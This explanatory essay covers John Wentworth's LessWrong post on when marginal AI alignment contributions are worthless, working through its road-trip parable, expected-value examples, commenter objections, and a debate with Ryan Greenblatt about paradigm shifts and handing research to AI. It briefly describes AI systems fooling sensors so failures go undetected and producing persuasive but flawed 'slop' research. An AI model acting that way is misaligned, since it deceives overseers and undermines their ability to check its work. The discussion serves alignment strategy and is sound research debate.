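# John Wentworth's "So You Want To Make Marginal Progress...": when small contributions to AI alignment research count

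## What does the post say?

AI alignment research aims to keep AI systems acting as people want and under human control. Researchers disagree about how much work remains. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, described a researcher who had quit a safety job because he expected current strategies to be enough. The article itself said that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

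John Wentworth is an independent AI alignment researcher who is particularly interested in abstraction (how minds form concepts) and agency (how goal-directed systems work). On 7 February 2025 he published a short post called "So You Want To Make Marginal Progress..." on LessWrong, a discussion site where alignment researchers share much of their work. The site's moderators later curated the post, selecting it for a wider readership. The moderator who announced this said they had previously had only a vague sense of how anyone could help with a hard problem without tackling its central difficulty.

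The post is a parable about a car journey and a few paragraphs of argument. Wentworth claims that a small contribution to an unsolved problem usually turns out to be worthless, unless it fits whatever solution somebody eventually finds to the main difficulty.

### The essay that came before

In December 2024 Wentworth had published a longer and much harsher piece, *The Field of AI Alignment*, subtitled "A Postmortem, and What To Do About It". It opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers do the same, working on problems because they are easy and neglecting the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He had hoped that the field would settle on a paradigm (a shared set of methods and assumptions) and then speed up, but by the end of 2024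 he thought that hope was basically dead.

Much of his explanation is about selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has fooled the cameras and sensors that people would use to check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He produces some toy results. In Wentworth's opinion, they bring no probable bottleneck any closer to a solution, but they are tangible, so Bob keeps going and funders keep paying him. It is much easier to see that Bob is producing something than to measure whether his work helps humanity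 survive. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left in it will be working on easy things.

Wentworth tells a similar story about companies. A chief executive wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy, so he or she meets two prominent safety thinkers. One believes alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. A motivated listener could just about read the other's views as permission to race, and the company adopts those views as its official safety model.

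He doesn't think selection accounts for everything, because individual newcomers drift towards easy problems too. In his example, Carol starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that tampering with the sensors could make some failures undetectable, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. She sees no way to do it, so within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier, then justifies this afterwards. Perhaps she adds a simplifying assumption and declares the problem impossible without it, or says that her work is only meant for near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problems themselves. Most commonly, according to Wentworth, she just doesn't think about it, since the people around her treat her work as useful. He also lists the rationalization that leads to the later post, in which Carol says she isn't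 trying to solve the full problem, but hopes that work on an easier version will make "useful marginal progress".

His remedy in the essay is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who would form a community mostly separate from the existing field. In his experience, such people see ways to start on problems where Carol sees none. LessWrong users reviewed the essay as part of their review of 2024 posts, and the organiser who announced the outcome in *Voting results for the 2024 Review* called one of the reviews of it particularly interesting.

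As an argument against marginal work, though, the essay has an obvious gap, because explaining why Carol uses the phrase "marginal progress" doesn't show whether she is wrong. People sometimes rationalize their way to true conclusions. Wentworth says he is taking the streetlight charge mostly as given and isn't trying to convince anyone who doubts it. He also grants that, under his selection model, the easy things could be the right things to work on. The February post addresses the same phrase, but its argument is about how the parts of a problem fit together, so it applies just as much to a researcher who has never avoided a hard problem.

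### Seven friends and a road trip

The parable is set before online maps. Seven friends need a driving route from their parking lot in San Francisco to their hotel in Los Angeles. Alice takes on the "central bottleneck", choosing the main route, and works out that they should probably take the I-5, an inland highway, for most of the way. (She is not the Alice of the December essay.) This takes her a while, and in the meantime the other six each try to make a little progress.

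| Friend | Contribution | Once Alice has chosen the I-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | The main route | Everyone else's work has to fit it |
| The Subproblem Solver | A route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo | Useless: the I-5 misses that whole area |
| The Forward Chainer | Roads from the parking lot heading south and a little east | Useless: the fastest way begins by going east |
| The Backward Chainer | Roads from the hotel heading north and a little west | Useless, but a near miss |
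| The Very General Helper | Snacks | Useful |
| The Clever One | A gas station in Paso Robles, about halfway | Useless: there are gas stations on the I-5 |
| The One Who Actually Thought This Through A Bit | Routes to the hotel from the I-5 and from route 1 | Useful: the friends follow the first of them |

The four who failed all had sensible reasons for what they did. The Subproblem Solver saw that a road from Monterey to San Luis Obispo would cover a good part of the distance, since San Luis Obispo is much closer to Los Angeles. This was correct, and the road would have helped a group driving down the coast.

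Two of the friends are named after general methods of planning. Forward chaining means starting from what one can do now and taking steps that seem to lead towards the goal. From San Francisco, the step that seems to lead towards Los Angeles is a step south, but the fast road lies to the east, so the Forward Chainer's sense of progress was misleading from the first junction. Backchaining means starting from the goal and repeatedly asking what would have to come just before it. Wentworth's Backward Chainer uses a cruder method, following a compass bearing away from the hotel. This nearly works, because only a few routes look better than the I-5 by that test, but Wentworth puts this down to dumb luck. Both terms were used in advice on planning and careers well before the post. Clearer Thinking's 2021 podcast episode *Clearer paths and sharper ideas (with Lynette Bye)* covered them along with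 "theory of change", an account of how a piece of work leads to its intended outcome.

The Clever One's failure is the most instructive of the four because she got half of it right. The friends would probably need gas whichever way they went, so she had picked a subproblem that would still be there after Alice had finished. But her solution was a particular gas station in Paso Robles, near the coast, which was useful only if the route passed Paso Robles. The route turned out to follow the I-5, so going there would have meant a long detour, and another station was easy to find on the highway.

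The snacks were still useful because people eat them on any road. The One Who Actually Thought This Through A Bit had to work harder. She realised at the start that Alice's answer would change all the subproblems the others were working on, so she looked at the map for one that it wouldn't change much. The mountains just north of Los Angeles have only a couple of easy passes, one for the I-5 and one near the coast for route 1, and any plausible route Alice chose would go through one of them. She worked out the way to the hotel from both, so she had the last part of the drive ready when Alice announced the I-5.

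Half of her work was wasted because nobody needed the directions from route 1. She could foresee this, but doing the extra work meant she didn't have to know Alice's answer in advance.

### The hidden requirement

Wentworth uses "bottleneck" to mean the part of a problem that is hardest or takes the most resources, and whose solution shapes all the other parts. A marginal contribution is work on a subproblem that isn't the bottleneck. This differs a little from the everyday sense of "marginal", which is just "small". An afternoon's insight into the main route wouldn't count as marginal, but surveying every gas station in California would, even though it took a year.

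Wentworth says marginal work has a "hidden extra requirement". A solution to a lesser subproblem has to work well with the whole range of solutions people might find to the other subproblems, above all to the bottleneck. A partial solution generalizes robustly if it stays useful across most of the ways someone might solve the bottleneck. The snacks are useful however the bottleneck is solved, while the gas station in Paso Robles is useful for only a few solutions.

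Alice is mostly free of this requirement. If her route had passed fewer decent places to stop for lunch, the friends would have put up with it, because the main route was hard to find and changing a plan for lunch or gas takes less effort than finding another route. When the Clever One's gas station didn't fit with Alice's highway, nobody considered giving up the highway. Whoever works on the bottleneck can leave the adapting to everyone else, who has to do it before knowing what to adapt to.

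Wentworth concludes from this that readers who don't claim to be among the great minds of the field, and only want to add something modest, have a task that is in this one respect harder than solving the central problem. Alice can use any route that works, but the others need something that works with a route they haven't seen. He adds, partly echoing the December essay, that people probably choose marginal work in large part to avoid worrying about the central problems. If he is right, they are avoiding thinking they need to do, because choosing marginal work well requires thinking about the central problem at least enough to guess what form its solution might take.

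Wentworth writes that without robust generalization, most likely "your contribution will not be small; it will be completely worthless." This is because solving a bottleneck changes what the rest of the problem looks like, so work designed for the problem as it looked before will probably not fit afterward.

Wentworth puts the argument in general terms, addressing it to "<your research field here>", but he says in a footnote which field he has in mind: "Ok, fine, it's AI alignment/safety." Whether the argument holds for problems less tidy than a road trip is a separate question, as is whether alignment has a bottleneck of this kind.

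Wentworth describes two strategies for a marginal contributor, each named after one of the friends whose work remained useful. The Very General Helper's strategy is to supply something so broadly useful that its value hardly depends on what the solution turns out to be. In a research field, the closest equivalent to snacks might be office space or money. This strategy requires almost no insight into the problem.

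The other strategy, that of The One Who Actually Thought This Through A Bit, requires much more. A researcher has to survey the plausible solutions to the bottleneck without knowing which will win, find a subproblem that most of them share, and solve it without tacitly assuming one of them. Wentworth asks for robustness in both the choice of subproblem and its solution, and The Clever One, who managed only the first, shows why the second matters. Her friend with the two mountain passes also had a map, so she could see where the roads ran together even though she couldn't tell which one Alice would pick.

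All seven friends in the parable know their target from the start, down to the hotel, but they don't know the main route. The common summary of the post, "know the end-to-end target", therefore misdescribes the parable, and Wentworth doesn't use that phrase. The Backward Chainer is the hardest friend to square with that summary, because he begins at the hotel door and still finds nothing the others can use. Knowing the destination does matter, because the passes north of Los Angeles are only relevant to someone whose hotel lies beyond them. But all the failed plans were aimed at the right city. A researcher could likewise have a clear and correct picture of aligned AI, and spend years on a component that the eventual method of achieving it doesn't need.

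## When is a small contribution worthless rather than merely small?

Suppose there really is one bottleneck (Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, denies it). Wentworth still has to get from "nobody has solved the bottleneck yet" to "most small contributions will be worthless". His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The solution to the bottleneck will determine what the other subproblems look like.
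2. Nobody knows yet what that solution will be.
3. Most partial work fits only a few of the possible solutions.
4. So people will end up discarding most partial work.

The first step should usually hold, since the lesser parts are easier to replace than the bottleneck, as the gas station was. But dropping a piece of work only makes sense if nobody can easily adapt it. In the parable every contribution either fits or doesn't, whereas a researcher whose method clashes with the eventual solution can sometimes repair it with less work than starting again, so the original work keeps some of its value.

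The third step has a bigger gap, because it counts solutions without weighing them by how likely they are. If there were a hundred conceivable routes to Los Angeles, but a 90% chance that the friends would take one particular highway, a gas station on that highway would fit only one route in a hundred and still be very useful to find. Wentworth's conclusion also requires that no small group of solutions be much more likely than the rest.

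Even the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "most likely worthless" describes the typical outcome, and someone choosing a project should care about the average. A lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying $1,000 is most likely worthless, but it's worth $100 on average, so buying it for $50 is a good bet. In *leogao's shortform*, the machine learning researcher leogao writes that most well-executed research is useless because it went in the wrong direction. This is one researcher's impression, not a count, but it supports Wentworth's fourth step. However, the same list of lessons describes research impact as extremely long-tailed, with a few projects accounting for most of it, and leogao thinks research is hardly worth doing unless one aims for that tail. If both observations are right, most of a field's work could turn out to be useless even if its projects were chosen well.

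One commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar distinction. Some people defend an obscure project by pointing out that penicillin was discovered by accident, but have no idea how their own project might matter. Others expect their work to be irrelevant in 18 months but can explain why it would make a major difference if it succeeded. Both groups will probably produce nothing, but only the second has a reason to go ahead.

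### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration, apart from a 65% that comes from a comment on the post. Say that a contribution has some value V if it fits the route the friends end up taking, and no value otherwise. Its expected value is then

V × (p₁ + p₂ + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the routes it fits. Robust generalization makes the sum in the brackets larger. Specializing usually makes V larger, because a solution designed for one route can take advantage of everything particular to that route.

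The friends could have directions worth 10 but only if they take the I-5, directions worth 6 on either the I-5 or route 1, or snacks worth 4 on any route.

| Chance of I-5 | Chance of route 1 | I-5 only (worth 10) | Both routes (worth 6) | Any route (worth 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20% | **6.5** | 5.1 | 4 |
| 45% | 40% | 4.5 | **5.1** | 4 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.6 | **4** |

The specialized directions are worth more than the snacks whenever the I-5 is more than 40% likely to be the route. The strategy of The One Who Actually Thought This Through A Bit is best in the middle row, where two known routes share most of the probability. When the probability is spread thinly over many routes, the snacks are worth much more. If the I-5 has a 5% chance, directions for it would have to be worth 80 to match the snacks.

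One commenter proposed the same test as a ratio. A solution that is five times less general than another should be more than five times as good, where "good" means usefulness multiplied by ease of finding. Ease of finding matters because general solutions can be very hard to get. For example, a general solution worth 4 that a researcher has a one in four chance of finding has an expected value of only 1. Another commenter pointed out that when computer scientists know of no efficient general solution to a problem, they often assume extra structure that may not be there, so that they can solve at least some cases in a reasonable time.

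### Betting on a likely route

Ruby, a LessWrong user, objected that betting on one likely route would in many cases have a higher expected value than looking for something useful on every route, even though the work might all be for nothing. Suppose there are two main candidates for Alice's route, with a small chance of a surprise, and Ruby thinks the I-5 has a 65% chance. If other people are already buying snacks and working on directions that cover several routes, it seems reasonable for Ruby to assume the I-5 and do something that will definitely help if the assumption is right. Ruby added that people who do this should keep track of the route they're betting on, and maybe switch when the evidence changes.

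In the example, Ruby's bet has an expected value of 6.5, and the snacks are worth 4. Ruby can also misjudge the odds by a fair amount without losing much. If Ruby is overconfident and the I-5 has only a 30% chance, the bet's expected value drops to 3, slightly less than the snacks. The bet would be much worse than the snacks only if Ruby were wrong that the I-5 is a serious candidate.

Wentworth agreed. He replied that anyone who knows enough to put 65% on one major route is "good", and that the challenging case is when "you have no idea what the options even are" and the space of possibilities is huge.

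This is a large concession, because the post warns marginal contributors in general, and after the reply the warning covers only people who can't list the serious options, or whose list is so long that no entry has much of a chance. It's also slightly awkward for the parable. There are only a few sensible ways to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles, so a friend who looked at the map for ten minutes could have bet on the I-5, as Ruby suggests. Wentworth wants to apply the parable's lesson to problems where the options are unknown or too numerous for such a bet.

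The hard case is also a problem for Wentworth's own advice, because it is unclear how a researcher could find work that fits most of the plausible solutions without knowing what they are. One answer is that people can sometimes know a constraint on the solutions without being able to list them. Somebody who knew about the two mountain passes but had never seen a road map of California could still prepare for both. Wentworth's idea of a robust bottleneck, a subproblem that blocks many different plans, relies on this kind of knowledge.

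### How general is general enough?

Other commenters accepted that generality is valuable but thought Wentworth asked for too much of it. One compared his advice to playing a game using only strategies that ignore the opponent's moves, or founding only startups that solve the typical person's problem. This commenter saw value in many solutions that each generalize weakly, even if only a few prove useful.

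Another commenter, defending general work, replied that general solutions matter most in fields like alignment, with few researchers and an enormous number of possible solutions, and put the line between weak and strong generality at around 15–30%. The two then realised that they were measuring generality differently. The defender meant the chance that a partial solution ends up in the final solution, assuming that somebody finds one. The critic preferred the chance that anyone uses it in later work, and thought that 20% on this measure, or 1% on the defender's, was enough to justify a person's time.

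So the 20% and the 1% both come from the critic, and they are closer than they look. Later researchers can use a result even if none of it survives into the final solution, so the same work could easily score 20% on one measure and 1% on the other. Still, 1% is very permissive. In the example above, a contribution with a 1% chance of fitting would have to be worth 400 to match the snacks.

The critic asked about later work because researchers are bad at judging in advance what a final solution will include, and much better at judging what their neighbours could use. Temporary improvements also have value, as with the treatment of HIV in rich countries. But the critic admitted that a group of researchers can use each other's results while nobody outside the group needs any of them. This is a serious problem for the measure, because the sort of work Wentworth complained about in his December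 essay would score highly on it. The defender wasn't persuaded and kept looking mainly for general solutions, but gave a 35% chance that people find a "semi-robust" solution good enough to prevent AI from killing everyone.

Another commenter worried that if people followed Wentworth's advice and optimized for robust generality, most would become very general helpers, which would be very harmful. The worry has some merit, because the value of general help depends on how much of it there already is. The friends need one load of snacks. If the first is worth 4 and the second adds only 1, the next person should bet on the I-5 as soon as it has more than a 10% chance. Ruby's objection depends heavily on the car already having a general helper in it.

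### Twenty people on twenty routes

The LessWrong writer Kaj Sotala objected that it isn't necessarily wrong for a group to have many people working on subproblems that turn out to be worthless, though each person may find it unsatisfying. One of them might unexpectedly solve the bottleneck, or several might each make a little progress that lets somebody else solve it. The wasted work would then have been part of finding useful pieces that nobody could have picked out beforehand. When Sotala had a hypothesis of his own, he had often been glad that so many scientists had studied so many seemingly insignificant things, because some of it usually turned out to bear on his question.

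Suppose the example has twenty routes, each with a 5% chance of being the right one, and one person can do the work for one route. Anyone who prepares for a single route can expect to contribute 0.5. If twenty people each prepare for a different route, one of them will have the right one, so the group is certain to deliver 10. The average per person is still 0.5, and nineteen people still end up with nothing.

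The difference is what the group could have done instead. If the friends can eat only one load of snacks, twenty people buying snacks produce a total of 4, much less than twenty specialists. One general helper and nineteen specialists do better still, with an expected total of 13.5. But if twenty general helpers could each find a different task worth the full 4, they would produce 80, far more than the specialists. Sotala's case is therefore strongest in a field that soon runs out of general things to do.

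It also depends on the list of routes. If there is only a 10% chance that the right route is among the twenty, the specialists can expect a total of 1 between them, which is less than a single load of snacks is worth. To do better than the snacks, they need a list with more than a 40% chance of including the right route. If the right route isn't on the list, all twenty get nothing, and so would another twenty people working from the same list.

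The specialists also have to spread out, which they may not do on their own. The LessWrong post *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument about two rival theories, one with slightly better evidence. Each scientist would be rational to believe the better-supported theory and work on that basis, but a community that wants to reach the truth shouldn't put everyone on it. Ruby's advice has the same problem if everybody follows it. With a 65% chance of the I-5 and a 35% chance of one other route, twenty people who all prepare for the I-5 can expect 6.5 in total. Moving one of them to the other route raises this to 10. A researcher would move voluntarily if they asked only what the group would lack without them, but not if they asked which route was most likely.

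Philosophers of science disagree about how strongly to favour variety. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argued that deliberately looking for novel approaches isn't always the best way to make discoveries. They also argued that errors in an earlier paper by Weisberg and Muldoon meant it had failed to show that dividing up the work helps a community gain knowledge. The sums above favour variety partly because they give no value to a second person on the same route, when in research a second person often adds something.

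Wentworth agreed with Sotala that it's hard to tell which small pieces of research will be useful, but he didn't think people are so ignorant that they should treat all research as equally promising. He said that some of the work researchers devote their lives to is predictably worthless, and that the main test he knows for spotting it is whether the work generalizes robustly. He thought Sotala's own experience supported this, because the old results that help strangers in unexpected ways will systematically be the ones that generalize. He added that arguments like Sotala's felt motivated to him by a wish to believe that all research is valuable or that one's own is, though he wasn't necessarily accusing Sotala of this.

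This reply is partly right, because a route with practically no chance of being the right one adds practically nothing to the group's total, and a researcher who could have known this has no excuse for taking it. But Sotala's argument needs only some of the work to be hard to predict, and Wentworth grants that. Another commenter sarcastically asked him whether the mold in a contaminated petri dish, or photographic film that fogged for no obvious reason, had looked robustly generalizable. These observations led to penicillin and the discovery of radioactivity. The examples show that the test would miss some important discoveries, but they don't help anyone choose a project, since nobody could have planned either accident.

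Sotala accepted that people often argue this way for the reason Wentworth gave, but he had the opposite bias in mind. In the communities around LessWrong and effective altruism, he wrote, it sometimes feels as though everyone, himself included, wants to synthesize across disciplines and solve the key bottlenecks, while fewer people want to do the "stamp collecting" that such syntheses need. He sketched a toy model in which a given number of useful empirical results supports a limited number of theoretical discoveries, and a theoretical discovery earns far more prestige than an empirical result. Suppose the existing results support two discoveries and ten theorists are already looking for them. An eleventh theorist has about an 18% chance of getting credit for one of them, but the field still ends up with two discoveries and would have gained more from another empiricist.

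Sotala said his point matters only if a field has too many theorists. He didn't know whether that was true and could easily imagine the opposite. He also said the point didn't apply to most of the post, which isn't about theory and data. But it shows how a researcher could follow Wentworth's advice sincerely and still choose badly, by mistaking what sounds general and important for what others will need.

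### What a project leaves behind when its result doesn't fit

So far a contribution has counted only if its result fits the final route, but people who work on the wrong route can still gain skills and sometimes learn which routes don't work. One commenter imagined travellers who, unlike Wentworth's friends, haven't chosen a destination city. Picking hotels in random cities would probably teach them how to pick a hotel. The commenter expected Wentworth to approve of this if it was part of a plan to learn a general skill, but worried that telling people to do only the most important thing paralyses beginners who need to start somewhere. This is a good reason for a newcomer to spend a few months on a project that will probably lead nowhere, though it gets weaker with each further year.

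Ruling out routes helps everyone who is still looking. If somebody shows that eighteen of the twenty equally likely routes are dead ends, the probability of each remaining route rises from 5% to 50%, and specializing starts to make sense. One commenter compared science to driving with a map that shows roads but no intersections, so people have to go down each road to see whether it connects. In this comparison, no one's work is wasted, although those who find the connecting roads get nearly all the credit. However, a failure has to be informative to help. The Subproblem Solver found a good road from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, but the friends learned nothing from it about whether the I-5 was faster.

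The essay *Hack Away at the Edges* gives a real example of informative failure in the Polymath project, an open online collaboration started by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Top mathematicians made mistakes and went down wrong paths in public, and others quickly refined or discarded their ideas. After 37 days Gowers was confident that they had solved his original problem and a harder one that included it. But the participants were working on the main problem itself, so although their steps were small in the everyday sense, in Wentworth's terms they were all helping Alice.

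Work can also be useful before anyone has solved the bottleneck. A commenter suggested adding a Time Buyer to the story, who finds measures that wouldn't work on the hardest version of the problem but hold off disaster while Alice is still thinking. These measures don't have to fit Alice's answer, because they are needed only until she has one.

Instruments are probably the best option for someone who wants to help generally and can offer more than snacks. Another commenter pointed out that people need a reasonably up-to-date map before they plan a route by hand. Better ways of gathering information and making measurements tend to be useful for many purposes, including ones their inventors never thought of. The commenter's main example was the importance of a better magnifying glass to medicine. A map is useful whichever route the friends take, and it also helps Alice choose one. For AI,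 the commenter tentatively suggested interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems. How broadly useful that research turns out to be depends on whether tools made for today's systems still work on later ones.

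## Does AI alignment have one central unsolved problem?

In the parable, everyone can see that choosing the main route is the bottleneck. Wentworth's post doesn't argue that alignment has a comparable bottleneck. The moderator who curated the post thought it was important to ask to what extent a field has one obstacle that outweighs everything else, but said the post hadn't really made the case.

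### Five improvements of 10%

Greenblatt objected that many fields don't have a problem like this. Most of their progress comes from making small components work slightly better, and the components are compatible enough that people can improve one without redoing the others. His main example is making AI systems more capable with current methods. One team can collect better training data while others improve the architecture (the layout of the neural network), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) or the hardware. Greenblatt said the components are mostly independent and the gains mostly multiply. He also listed medicine, mechanical engineering, education, computer chess and SAT solving (working out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula).

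Suppose five teams each improve a different component by 10%, and the gains multiply. The whole system gets about 61% better, since 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. No team has to wait for Alice to solve a central problem first, and if one team fails, the other four still make the system about 46% better.

But if a sixth component doesn't work at all, the product is zero however many 10% gains the others make, so that component is a bottleneck in a strict sense. Wentworth's conclusion also requires that solving the sixth component would change the other five so much that the old gains no longer apply. Otherwise, those five gains would be worth 61% again as soon as somebody got the sixth component working. So the disagreement is as much about whether the parts are independent as about whether one of them is hardest.

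Wentworth replied that fields basically always have a big central problem, but that in some, including deep learning today, people have already solved it, so only small pieces of progress remain. He added that if the current paradigm can't solve some problem, that problem is the central one, and small improvements within the paradigm probably won't carry over to whatever replaces it.

This reply makes Wentworth's claim hard to test, because wherever small improvements add up, he can say that somebody must have already solved the central problem. Greenblatt answered that people inside a field often can't tell whether it has been solved, and that progress seemed more continuous to him than Wentworth's model suggests. If Greenblatt is right, alignment researchers can't settle the question by asking whether their field feels stuck.

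Greenblatt agreed that a paradigm shift can invalidate a lot of earlier work, and said one had happened at some point in every field on his list. But he didn't think it was obvious that alignment would have one before AI systems make human researchers obsolete.

### Can anyone tell where the bottleneck is?

A mechanical engineer who now works in AI governance doubted one of Greenblatt's examples. In the engineer's experience of developing new products, such as a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out the requirements, like which tools the robot has to support and how far it has to move. If the requirements are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. In more standardized work, such as heating and ventilation, people already know what users need, so the bottleneck may be a lot of small things.

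Someone pointed out that a surgical robot is a single application, while Greenblatt was talking about whole fields, and that it's unclear which alignment resembles. The engineer agreed that progress in robotics as a whole is more like a lot of small improvements, but thought that one or a few large bottlenecks often hold the field back in any five-year period. Right now these are mostly machine vision and batteries. Ten or fifteen years ago they may have been slow processors or weak motors, and before that gearboxes, which are now so good that there is little left to improve.

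This history partly supports both sides. Robotics has had real bottlenecks, so Greenblatt's picture is incomplete. But the engineer's account doesn't suggest that better gearboxes made earlier work on motors useless, which is the kind of effect Wentworth's warning depends on.

The commenter who had defended weakly general solutions suspected that "centrality" is mainly useful for telling a field's story afterwards. Ageing may contribute to many diseases, but the research consists of many small problems, and the commenter saw little use in judging each one by whether it helps to "solve ageing". The other person in that discussion, who believes in central problems, admitted to having made a similar mistake about cancer by treating many small problems as one bottleneck. Another commenter thought fields have central questions, usually with two rival answers. Sometimes one answer is wrong, as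 phlogiston was, and sometimes both remain useful.

A field can also have a bottleneck that nobody has found. The seven friends didn't have this problem, since they knew that the main route was the hard part. In a discussion under a short post by the alignment researcher Mark Xu, one commenter doubted that people can reliably locate bottlenecks by thinking, before trying things to see what works. If the bottleneck could be in many places, work on any of them is informative, because success makes that place less of a worry and failure is evidence that the bottleneck is there. Someone replied that the objection was reasonable for cases where people lack the information, but that in alignment they have enough.

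CapResearcher, a LessWrong user, defends work on the easy parts of alignment while accepting that it often makes no progress on the hard parts. The defense draws on the history of ChatGPT, which was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which was a larger GPT-2, and so on back to recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. Enough of these small steps led to systems that seemed impossible in 2014. CapResearcher doesn't expect anyone to stumble on a general alignment method this way, at least not before somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). But if the hard parts require insights far beyond anyone's reach, CapResearcher argues, researchers have to start with the early steps that might lead to them. They should keep checking whether the hard parts have come within reach, and accept that much of their work won't contribute to the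 eventual solution.

The history is selective, since it includes only the steps that led somewhere. It also comes from a field where researchers could measure whether each new model was better than the last. But one step, attention, is a good example of a marginal contribution that lasted. Attention lets a network weigh which parts of a text matter most, and it began as an addition to recurrent networks. The transformer, the design behind the GPT models, kept attention and dropped the recurrent network. Attention therefore passed Wentworth's test of robust generalization, but this would have been hard to predict when researchers were adding it to recurrent networks.

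### Paradigm change and handoff

Wentworth told Greenblatt it was "extremely obvious" that a paradigm shift would invalidate much of current AI safety work before superintelligence. He expected them to disagree about whether the shift would come before or after AI systems take over most of the research. If it comes after, human researchers can reasonably spend their time improving current methods, because AI systems will do the work of adapting to the shift.

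Greenblatt thought this could happen. He wasn't sure that people would have a new paradigm, or need one, before a handoff. A handoff means turning over all technical and strategic work, including alignment research, to AI systems that are better than humans at every cognitive task.

Wentworth's objection was "slop", by which he means work that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't. For example, an AI assistant might produce alignment research that convinces its user but is true only of systems built like today's. If the user relies on it and later systems work differently, the method would fail when it matters most. To notice the flaw in time, people would need to understand a lot about which results carry over between paradigms. Wentworth thinks this kind of failure is a very plausible way for humanity to die.

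A full handoff adds another danger, because AI systems in charge of research would build more powerful successors, which would build their own, and all of them would have to stay aligned. Wentworth argues that anyone who could reliably tell slop from good research and keep all the successors aligned would already have solved the core of the superintelligence alignment problem. On this view, a handoff can't be the way to solve that core problem, because the problem has to be solved before a handoff is safe.

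Greenblatt asked whether the same would be true of a handoff to aliens or to another group of humans. Wentworth said that aliens would kill us through slop, while with humans it would depend on the details. People often trust others with work they can't check themselves, and can do so because they know a fair amount about how other people think and what they want. A safe handoff therefore doesn't always require a complete solution to alignment. For AI, the question is how much people can learn about a system without such a solution.

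Greenblatt suggested that people could assess the system's judgement, taste and way of reasoning from things other than its alignment research. If those qualities were good enough, people could trust it with research they couldn't evaluate. The system might even decide that something other than alignment research was the better way to proceed.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "process-focused" evaluation. In his example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book or ask how reliable the professors who wrote it are. Carlsmith warns that evidence of reliability may be harder to get for AI systems. People often have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do good research and not just to please the reviewer.

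Carlsmith also describes a stage before handoff, in which AI systems do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts while people may still supervise and evaluate it. Wentworth's argument about successors is weaker here because people can still intervene, but his worry about slop still applies. Carlsmith would start with empirical alignment research, which he thinks people can evaluate about as well as ordinary science. AI systems could then do a huge amount of it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research, which people now judge mostly by thinking about it. He believes there is "a real shot" at making this work. If he's right, developing better ways to evaluate research would be a good project for a marginal contributor, since they would be useful for many different solutions to the central problem.

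Greenblatt thought that thoughtful, laborious use of current strategies, with many experiments, might reduce the risk from handing off to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and he could imagine being persuaded of a considerably lower figure. A 25% risk is still terrible, and the estimate is a personal judgement about an unusually careful effort, which companies in a race may not make. But if it is even roughly right, and people do make the effort, improving current methods is a good bet by the same expected-value reasoning that favoured the I-5.

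Wentworth asked whether Greenblatt expected "jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet, to run neural networks, and said he had trouble thinking of any current alignment technique that would plausibly work on them. Greenblatt agreed that such machines would very likely use something totally different from machine learning, but he had in mind an earlier stage, when people might reach vastly superhuman AI by scaling up machine learning. He said they could deliberately stay with deep learning, even if another approach was more competitive, so that they could keep using their existing safety tools.

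Wentworth thought this very unlikely and wasn't sure it would work even in principle, but he accepted that somebody could try it by turning down every opportunity to change paradigm. The value of today's small improvements therefore depends partly on what developers choose to do. A company that expects its rivals to switch to a more powerful approach has a strong reason to switch first.

### Research by AI systems in 2026

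AI systems have since done enough research that people can check it for slop. They have been extremely successful in mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, introduced a broad collection of results from one of the company's internal models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique gives, so computer scientists don't expect any fast algorithm to do it.

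The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She could not read the paper without AI help, and found much of it unclear and its citations often irrelevant. In a sense the paper was the opposite of slop, because it looked bad but was correct. Mathematicians could rely on the theorem before they understood the proof.

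They couldn't do this for everything OpenAI released. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue of the results, not all of them had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of those without one "could have issues".

Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the proof uses a new code (a redundant way of writing information that helps expose errors) rather than the long code or the short code. This fits Wentworth's warning that the solution to a bottleneck may look nothing like what people prepared for. But Moshkovitz also noticed that OpenAI had direct proofs of the conjecture's main applications that don't rely on the conjecture, so it wasn't a bottleneck for them.

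Machine-learning research has no equivalent of Lean, but its results can often be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI systems could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Neither had seen the human paper or could use the internet. Fable's method produced no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human improvement, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training and excluding gains from lucky reruns.

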